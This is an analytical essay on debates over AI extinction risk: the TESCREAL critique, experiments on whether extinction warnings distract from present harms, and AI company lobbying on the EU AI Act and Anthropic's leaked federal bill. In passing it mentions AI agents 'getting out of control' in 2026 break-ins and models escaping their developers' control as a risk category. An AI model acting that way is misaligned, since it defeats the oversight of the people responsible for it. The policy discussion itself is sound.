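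Gebru and Torres conclude from this history that old prejudices persist in the movement to build AGI. Their evidence, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, includes a preoccupation with IQ and support for Charles Murray, a writer known for claims about race and intelligence. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* charges more bluntly that the movement's systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while its members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

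Torres's argument connects with criti-hype because it treats the promise and the warning as parts of one belief system. Torres thinks people who want to accelerate AI and people who fear it imagine the same future of digital minds and space colonies, and differ mainly on how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) records a related accusation from the ethics side, that members of an elite worry about extinction because it is the only harm from AI that would also affect them.

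The genealogy has some basis. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But the origin of an idea doesn't determine whether it is true. Galton also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers use to measure racial discrimination. And someone can worry about a machine that people can't switch off without holding any of the seven beliefs.

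Brennan gives the fullest reply in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. Brennan grants that the concept helps outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share but rarely state, but complains that Torres assumes anyone who holds one of the beliefs holds them all. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay kills people, yet the acronym puts them in the same movement. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who don't seem to agree about much, although a medieval peasant would notice that both believe in voting and in the right to criticise those in charge.

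Torres also accuses longtermists of being willing to sacrifice living people for trillions who may never exist. Brennan answers that people who work on AI risk generally expect dangerous AI within decades, so they are worried about people alive now. The real disagreement is therefore factual, since someone who doesn't think AI could kill us all in thirty years will worry more about climate change. Brennan adds that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. That support weakens the charge that calls to stop AI are really a way of promoting it.

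The paper also makes a safety argument that doesn't depend on its claims about eugenics. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build systems with a clear and limited purpose. Many people who fear extinction would accept that argument, and some would make it themselves.

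### Motive and truth

Extinction warnings may be true even if AI companies profit from them, just as a flood warning may be true when it comes from a firm that sells flood barriers. But the profit would change how much a listener should learn from a company's warning. A warning is evidence of danger to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to give it if the danger were real than if it were not.

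In an invented example, an executive would warn of extinction 90% of the time if the danger were real and 80% of the time if it were not, because the warning is good for business. A listener who had put the danger at 10% should raise that to about 11% after hearing the executive's warning. A scientist with nothing to gain would give the same warning 50% of the time if the danger were real and 5% of the time if it were not. That warning should raise the same listener's estimate from 10% to about 53%. The critics are therefore right to give Altman's signature little weight. But his signing is not a reason to lower the estimate below 10%, unless he would be more likely to warn of a false danger than a real one.

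Many of the people who warn of extinction are closer to the scientist than to the executive. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. People who are paid to sell a product don't usually behave like this. However, many of those who warn read the same books and talk to one another, so three hundred signatures are much weaker evidence than three hundred independent judgements.

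The AI Now Institute's reply to Hinton in particular is that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. This is often true and may be a good reason to blame them, but people who helped build a technology are still worth listening to about its dangers.

Campaigners and critics of hype also have interests. The Future of Life Institute raises money to prevent the disasters it warns about. Critics sell books and apply for grants, and when Mitchell criticised the pause letter she was working for Hugging Face, an AI company that may have had its own reasons to dislike a pause. These interests don't justify dismissing either her criticism or the arguments of the people she criticised.

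A company head can also believe the warning and benefit from it. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies the internet and society, uses the term TESCREAL as a criticism in Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, but he regards both the doomers and the accelerationists as sincere. The timing supports him. OpenAI said human-level AI could do society immense damage when it introduced itself in 2015, before it had a chatbot to sell. Gebru remembers that more than ten years before her 2023 conversation with Torres, people who talked about AI destroying humanity were on the fringe and others in the field laughed at them. The companies can't have invented the fear as an advertisement, because it is older than their business, but they may well have found it useful since.

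But sincerity is not much of a safeguard, because an executive who believes only his company can be trusted with a dangerous machine may resist outside control harder than one who just wants to make money.

### Whether the argument needs AI to be weak

Critics often treat two versions of the charge against the companies as one. In the first, the systems are too weak to threaten humanity, so the warnings are false and their only real use is to promote the product. *Humanity in the Age of AI* argued this in November 2025. It called current models "narrow, statistically trained artefacts" and said that none had ever come up with an AI design that people had not supplied. Bender and Hanna's ridicule also fits this version, since it is most effective if the systems are in fact unimpressive.

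Parts of the AI Now Institute chapter rely on the same assumption. The institute says the warnings present AI systems as all-powerful "when in reality they're flawed". It cites a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and it calls FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, a narrow test that suits the companies. But QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of FrontierMath's hardest tier and solved the last problem in that tier that no earlier AI had solved. Flaws are also not a good reason to think AI systems safe, because a system can be both flawed and powerful, like a lorry with bad brakes. Narayanan recognised this in 2023, when he worried that companies were connecting error-prone models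 to the internet, where their mistakes could do damage.

The other version makes no assumption about how capable AI is. AI companies may be right about the danger and still use it to win money, prestige and a say in the rules. Similarly, arms manufacturers may be right that a neighbouring country is preparing for war, but they shouldn't set the defence budget. Gebru and Torres make this kind of argument when they object that companies call themselves "AI safety" organisations while releasing unsafe products and gathering power. The argument gets stronger as AI becomes more capable, because the companies then control something more important.

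This second version challenges the company's proposed remedy, and the best way to test it is to look at what the companies asked lawmakers for. It isn't really about criti-hype, which requires exaggeration, and it doesn't imply that people should stop worrying about extinction. A supporter of the March letter could accept all of it, because they had already signed a demand that tech leaders not be the ones to decide.

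## Experiments on whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

In June 2023, a few weeks after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how people judge risks in public debate, discusses the editorial as an example of critics' calls to set extinction risk aside. Few of the people who complained in 2023 that extinction warnings distract from present harms offered any evidence.

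There is now good evidence about how extinction warnings affect the public, but much less about how they affect funders and governments.

### Public concern

The best test comes from Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part twice. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

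Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

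Participants then rated statements about existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI would cause, or be capable of causing, each outcome. They later suspected that this question mixed likelihood with significance, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. The third study used all three questions.

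If extinction warnings distract people from present harms, those who read the warnings should rate these harms lower than the control group did. The table shows how reading about extinction changed people's average ratings. An asterisk marks a change that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
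| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who read headlines about extinction thought AI was more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But they didn't become less worried about present harms in general, and in the first study they thought AI was more capable of causing those too.

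The −0.42 in the second study is the only result that favours the critics. Perhaps losing a job looks less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many at the usual 5% threshold can be expected to produce three or four false positives, so they corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, the result had a P value of 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold for significance.

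The third study didn't reproduce the result. This is a better reason to doubt it than the narrow miss, which alone doesn't justify dismissing it. The third study had more participants, and each rated every statement, whereas people in the second study rated only one of each kind. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points around the third study's estimate of +0.11, so a true fall of 0.42 among its participants is very unlikely. However, half of the people in the second study were British and nobody in the third was, so the effect may differ between the two countries.

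In the third study, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

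"Automatically" is a sensible qualification, because participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the critics complain about years of coverage. Participants could also say they were very worried about every risk at once, whereas front pages and budgets have limited room. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat chatbots as human, accepts that the experiments count against a simple version of the distraction argument about individuals, but says they leave open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites the contrary argument of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas create a "visibility gap" around already documented harms.

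Google searches give a rough idea of how attention changes over months. Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, compared searches before, during and after spring 2023, when the pause letter and the extinction statement made news. Searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and copyright were higher afterwards than before, as were searches for most of the ethics advocates and organisations he looked up. Critics of the companies also gained Twitter followers faster.

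ChatGPT had made people more curious about all AI topics, so Grunewald used a statistical model to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally. Most of the remaining effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When searches about extinction rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies), searches for Emily Bender rose by about 0.4 and searches for copyright fell by about 0.3. The rise in searches for Bender would make sense if reporters who covered the warnings also interviewed critics of them. But the model works only if no unmeasured event affected both kinds of search. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and leans towards the safety side, admits that this condition is unlikely to hold.

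In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four random messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. This made people choose between messages, which ratings don't require. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

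Three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a subject, and one unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. The test also predates the 2026 break-ins, which gave campaigners a concrete example of AI agents getting out of control. Still, it suggests that extinction warnings have had too little effect on most people to displace other concerns. Trippenbach and colleagues found the same pattern in search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement, and there were hardly any for "AI regulation" until August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

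Trippenbach and colleagues take the risk of catastrophe seriously, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns about the risks of AI. They advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children first, because public anger about a chatbot's part in a suicide could lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against larger dangers. They admit that the anger might lead only to parental controls. If they are right, campaigners who lead with extinction are mostly missing chances to advance their own cause.

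### Money and researchers

Grants measure resources more directly than searches do. Grunewald looked at what two large American foundations gave to organisations concerned with present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the spring's warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. On 1 November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

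This rules out an immediate collapse in funding, but not much more. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings. Nobody knows what the groups would have received if extinction had never made the news. The warnings may even have helped them, because a foundation that disliked the new emphasis on extinction could respond by funding work on present harms.

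Researchers are another limited resource. Roytburg and Miller, who found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers seldom work together, describe the distraction argument as a claim about finite talent, funding and attention, but decline to judge it. They used keyword lists and a language model to pick out the papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 conference papers published between 2020 and 2025. Of the papers they kept, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, 2,874 matched only safety keywords and 609 matched both. Ethics papers were therefore about as common as safety papers at these conferences, although totals for the whole period can't show whether ethics research was declining relative to safety research by the end.

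Roytburg and Miller also measured how far apart the researchers are by counting the co-authorship steps between safety and ethics researchers. Within five steps, 16.9% of these pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random. They also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the fields, only slightly more than the 52.9% found with shuffled labels. Most co-authorship networks probably depend on a few prolific people.

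Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the content of papers rather than co-authorship. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, some of them from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it discussed the other field and on how far it combined the two. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then scored 272 of the papers themselves. Their scores agreed only moderately with the model's at first. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the check was not fully independent.

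The study found that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field, while 1.48% of the ethics papers and 0.34% of the safety papers try to discredit it. One form of attack is the distraction argument.

If few researchers publish in both fields and the two groups seldom read each other's work, a new safety paper probably doesn't replace an ethics paper. Most safety researchers would presumably work in another area of computer science if they had never heard warnings about extinction. The fields could still compete for students, university posts and grants. Neither study measured any of this, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the influence of funding as an open question.

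### Places on the agenda

People can worry about both extinction and present harms, but a meeting has limited time, so discussing one can displace the other. The critics' best example is therefore the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

Two days before the AI summit began, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Connected by Data, a British campaign, organised the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. Cantwell-Corn (2023), writing for the campaign, quotes it at length in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The signatories included Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. They called the summit a "closed door event" that was "overly focused on speculation" about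 the remote risks of systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. They listed harms that people were already suffering, such as "being fired from your job by algorithm", and asked for the communities most affected to take part as equals. They also argued that dealing with these harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

The signatories were right about the agenda. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* openly named two kinds of risk as the meeting's focus, misuse and loss of control. The government's *AI Safety Summit day 1 and 2 programme* listed four discussions of risk on the first day. Three covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control, and the fourth covered everything that might go wrong as society adopted the most advanced AI.

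The critics also had a point about the companies. On the second day of the AI Safety Summit, according to a UK government statement (2023), leaders of ten AI companies joined ten countries and the European Union to discuss testing the next generation of models. But the companies also heard ideas that didn't suit them. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) record that the discussion of loss of control raised the possibility of restricting, or even pausing, some frontier development.

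The official documents did mention present harms. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists fairness, bias and privacy among issues it calls "critically important", but its agenda for future work covers only the most advanced systems. In the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants agree that governments should tackle current harms as urgently as frontier risks, which was easy to agree to because it required no action.

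Whether the summit's focus on extinction displaced other concerns depends on what would have happened without it. It seems more likely that Sunak would have held no summit than one about algorithmic firing. Grunewald reports the organisers' defence that national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. He compares this with environmental policy, where world leaders meet about climate change and leave litter and air pollution to local authorities. The comparison is limited, because companies also sell hiring software and face recognition across borders.

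In the same week, the Biden administration issued an executive order on AI that covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities. That October Buolamwini had warned that talk of hypothetical harms would shift resources and legislative attention away from existing ones, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Unlike the summit, the order addressed everyone's concerns, possibly because an executive order can be any length.

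The British government launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit on frontier risks, with a broad remit that ran from bias and misinformation to loss of control. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on freedom of speech or on bias, one of the critics' main concerns. But the government presented the change as a turn towards national security and crime, including fraud and child abuse images, so it is poor evidence that fear of extinction led the institute to drop bias.

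*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee also called apocalyptic fears exaggerated. The committee told policymakers not to let these fears distract from nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

Arvind Narayanan criticised the pause letter in 2023. After Hoes and Gilardi's study appeared, he said he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He didn't think the distraction argument had held up for policy either. He thought the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since the executive order, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

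### The logic of the argument

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) turns critics' statements in the press into a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them.

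Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. They think ChatGPT explains both the fear and the growth in generative AI investment, which rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. They point out that tobacco and energy executives gained great influence over policy while playing down the risks of their products. Against the claim about companies' framing, they cite OpenAI employees who complained in 2024 that the company's contracts stopped them from warning regulators. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models in 2024 but signed several about deepfakes.

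Newsom's decisions are good evidence against the claim that legislators have forgotten present harms. Some of the other replies are weaker. A company can silence its staff and still have a chief executive who talks about extinction. And fear of extinction has attracted at least some investment, if Gebru is right about who funded Anthropic. Swoboda and colleagues say there is no evidence that the warnings increased investment, but that alone doesn't show that they didn't.

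They rely mostly on Grunewald for the claim that attention to one risk need not reduce attention to another, so their paper does not independently confirm his. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. But they concede, against their own position, that some work on present harms, such as removing biased and toxic text from training data, may do little to prevent a catastrophe, and that a person with a fixed budget would then have to choose between the two.

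Swoboda and colleagues also leave out the simplest way distraction could happen. The organisers at Bletchley gave three of the four sessions to frontier risks because they thought those risks mattered most, which required no hype or scheming by executives. Critics would have to show that this was a mistake, and no survey or count of grants can settle that. For this reason, Grunewald came to think the question of distraction unimportant, since people who agreed about how likely and how serious the various harms were would have little left to argue about. Someone who thinks AI has almost no chance of killing everyone will regard those three sessions as a waste, even if everybody present cared deeply about discrimination, while someone who puts the chance at one in ten may think governments should have held them before 2023.

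## What AI companies asked lawmakers for, from the EU AI Act to Anthropic's draft bill

Lobbying leaves documents, so it is easier to check whether extinction warnings win companies favourable rules than whether they distract the public. On 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, Sam Altman asked a US Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away". Critics suspected OpenAI wanted to keep out competitors. Five weeks later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed that the company had been asking European officials for lighter rules on its own products.

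### Costly rules and weak rules

An established company can gain from regulation that drives out smaller competitors who can't afford to comply. Suppose a compulsory safety audit costs $5 million. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $5 billion a year, but 50% for one that earns $10 million.

Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor objected to licensing partly for this reason in June 2023, and developed the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think that limiting who may build AI concentrates power in a few companies and could make society less safe, because a flaw in one model would affect everyone who relied on it. Their argument applies even to a licence designed by honest people, which would still reduce the number of developers. But its strength depends on how dangerous AI is. Someone who expects a model to escape human control might accept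 a concentrated industry so that fewer companies could let that happen, as most people accept that few companies may enrich uranium.

A company can also gain by asking for weak rules that prevent stronger ones. In the United States the usual method is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Even without preemption, legislators who have just passed an AI law may feel no need to pass another for a few years.

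These strategies should lead companies to ask lawmakers for different things. A company that wants costly rules is likely to ask for stricter ones than independent experts recommend and to want them applied to small firms, while one that wants weak rules is likely to ask for exemptions, narrow definitions and limits on what other authorities can do.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried mainly that the industry would get no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen said that companies gain influence by steering what policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academics, and nine the management of information. Seven mentioned companies' status among officials,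 and seven their influence on the media.

The charge that extinction talk serves the companies is mostly about agenda-setting, so the interviews lend it some support. However, they record what 17 people believed, and a channel of influence that experts often notice may not be the most effective one. The companies' own documents are better evidence.

### OpenAI and the European AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it put the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems and defined risk by use, such as screening job applicants. Those duties didn't cover general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and so had no particular use. If a small firm built a hiring tool on OpenAI's GPT-3, the firm would have to comply, while OpenAI would be largely exempt.

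OpenAI wanted general-purpose systems kept out of the high-risk category. Three of its staff met Commission officials in June 2022 and, according to an official record, were worried that these systems would be classed as high-risk. In September the company sent a seven-page white paper, which Perrigo obtained through freedom of information requests. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", OpenAI wrote, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. The company opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work, because it thought a duty to label such material would be enough. It also asked for exemptions for drafting job descriptions and exam questions, and for permission to make urgent safety updates without waiting for a long official assessment.

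OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk, and it left out the amendment that OpenAI disliked. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, said, "They got what they asked for." But Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction, and some of the requests were sensible, since a system that drafts a job description poses little risk. The documents are therefore better evidence of what OpenAI wanted than of how much it changed the law.

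OpenAI's request for a licensing agency doesn't strictly contradict the white paper, which is eight months older and concerns weaker systems. A company could believe that GPT-3 was harmless and that its successors would need a licence. Still, it is convenient for a company to welcome rules for systems nobody has built while resisting rules for the ones on sale. In the same month as the Senate hearing, Altman told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous", so if OpenAI had proposed licensing to shut out competitors, it gave up the plan before it had shut out any.

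The white paper also differs from what the criti-hype argument would predict, because OpenAI used it to reassure officials rather than frighten them. OpenAI described its safeguards as "industry-leading" and suggested that they were a reason not to class its models as high-risk. Daniel Leufer of Access Now summarised the message as "trust us to self-regulate". The white paper is strong evidence for the critics' claim about companies' conduct, but the lobbying would have worked just as well if OpenAI had never mentioned extinction.

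### The critics' brief and the final Act

Critics of extinction talk were among those who wanted the Act to cover OpenAI's models. In April 2023, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Kak, Myers West, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) urged European legislators to regulate such models from the first stages of development. The AI Now Institute led the work with DAIR, and Timnit Gebru co-wrote it. According to Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, 57 organisations and individuals signed it.

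Kak and colleagues based their case on present harms. Models had produced hate speech and memorised people's phone numbers and medical documents. A business that licensed a model could not fix these faults because it had no access to the training data, so they argued that the developer should be responsible for them. They also attacked a clause in the version of the Act that the EU's member governments favoured, which would have freed a developer from its duties if its instructions ruled out all high-risk uses. They compared such disclaimers to privacy notices that nobody reads, and warned that narrow tests could turn compliance into a "superficial checkbox exercise".

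The brief called for broad rules on the grounds that a model that can do many things can do harm in ways no legislator has thought of. That is difficult to reconcile with the idea that critics of hype think AI too weak to need much regulation. People who worry about extinction make the same argument for broad rules. In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, also asked the EU to write general-purpose AI into the Act, and discussed third-party assessment and possible loopholes. The institute and the critics of hype had quarrelled in public in March, but by the summer they wanted much the same thing from the EU.

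In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken the rules by proposing codes of conduct for the most capable models in place of binding duties. France had its own developer, Mistral, which was trying to catch up with American companies and warned that the Act would hold it back. Challengers as well as incumbents can therefore use the fear of costly rules to argue for weak ones.

The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of those models must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. No regulator has to approve a model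 before its release, so the companies still do much of the checking themselves.

These duties have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can sign a code of practice to show compliance, and the code lists loss of control among the risks they must assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta, whose leaders had not signed the extinction statement, refused.

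In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Progressive critics have reason to be angry about the delay, since these rules address the harms they care about most. But the Commission's case for it was about cost and preparation, and had little to do with fear of extinction.

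### Anthropic's path to a federal bill

Anthropic is a better test of the capture claim than OpenAI, because it built its reputation on warning about catastrophe and asking for tough rules. Its record before 2026 was mixed. In 2024 it sought changes to SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom later vetoed. In a passage of its letter quoted by a commenter under *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, Anthropic asked legislators to focus on "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". The state would punish companies that caused a catastrophe instead of telling them how to prevent one. Deterrence is a reasonable way to deal with ordinary accidents but a poor way to deal with extinction, because nobody would be left to impose the punishment. OpenAI opposed the bill altogether.

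In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a milder California law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic said the law would "formalize practices" that it and other leading companies already followed. The law therefore required few changes from Anthropic, but it was a poor barrier to entry because it exempted start-ups and smaller companies.

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding regulation like that for aircraft, with compulsory tests for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company had supported disclosure laws because detailed rules written too early might have missed the real dangers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of wanting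 "strict rules to lock in its own dominance".

When the company's draft bill leaked four months later, the main accusation was the opposite. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026, after Anthropic showed it to congressional offices. It was weaker on several points than Amodei's public proposals. The table compares the two, and its entry for the June position on state laws comes from Quartz (2026).

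| | June 2026 proposals | Leaked draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | A government agency, or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects | Private evaluators that register with the government and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The government, with safeguards against favouritism | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves its case |
| State AI laws | They stand unless Congress passes something at least as rigorous | The bill overrides state rules on safety disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

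### What the draft bill contained

The draft covered models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) points out that this is a tenth of the threshold in SB 53, California's law, so Anthropic's bill reached further on this point. Outside evaluators would examine the models every 180 days. The developer could pay the evaluators if the fee did not depend on the result, and the evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger within 72 hours.

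To stop a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington to suspend it, initially for 45 days. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

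Most of the objections came from people who worry about catastrophe. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Unlike the draft, the FRONTIER Act would set standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price, a familiar problem wherever a company chooses and pays its own inspector.

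Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, objected that the draft would require judges to consider how suspending a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it in use. The draft would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. He thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it already was.

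The draft would also have overridden much of SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, all of which Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass. It gave the Commerce Department no power to write stricter standards later, so only a new act of Congress could have strengthened the rules. That is an odd choice for Anthropic, since Amodei, its chief executive, considers Congress slow and compares it to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research.

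The critics also have reservations about the FRONTIER Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an earlier version the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

Anthropic's draft would have let states keep their laws on child safety, civil rights, privacy and consumer protection, which deal with present harms. It put at risk the states' power to guard against catastrophe. This fits poorly with the charge that Anthropic was using fear of extinction to get favourable rules at the expense of people who suffer discrimination.

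### Anthropic's response

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft was a translation of the June proposals for a few congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his statement. Cimino said the company would rewrite the part on state laws, and that states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. He agreed that it was probably time to review the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, which came from California law. He defended the role of the courts, saying that the power to halt a model is large and officials could abuse it. He said some members of Congress would not support any bill that did not limit regulation somewhere.

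Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who takes extinction risk very seriously, accepts that officials might abuse the power but thinks Anthropic drew the wrong conclusion. Cimino had compared the arrangement to how the law handles urgent hazards at work. A bad decision about a workplace hazard is limited in scale, but one about a model that escapes control might be impossible to reverse. Mowshowitz therefore wants the government to suspend a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards. He says the government had already done this informally, and badly, to Anthropic's model Fable 5. Anthropic's fear of arbitrary officials therefore has some basis, even if it also suits the company.

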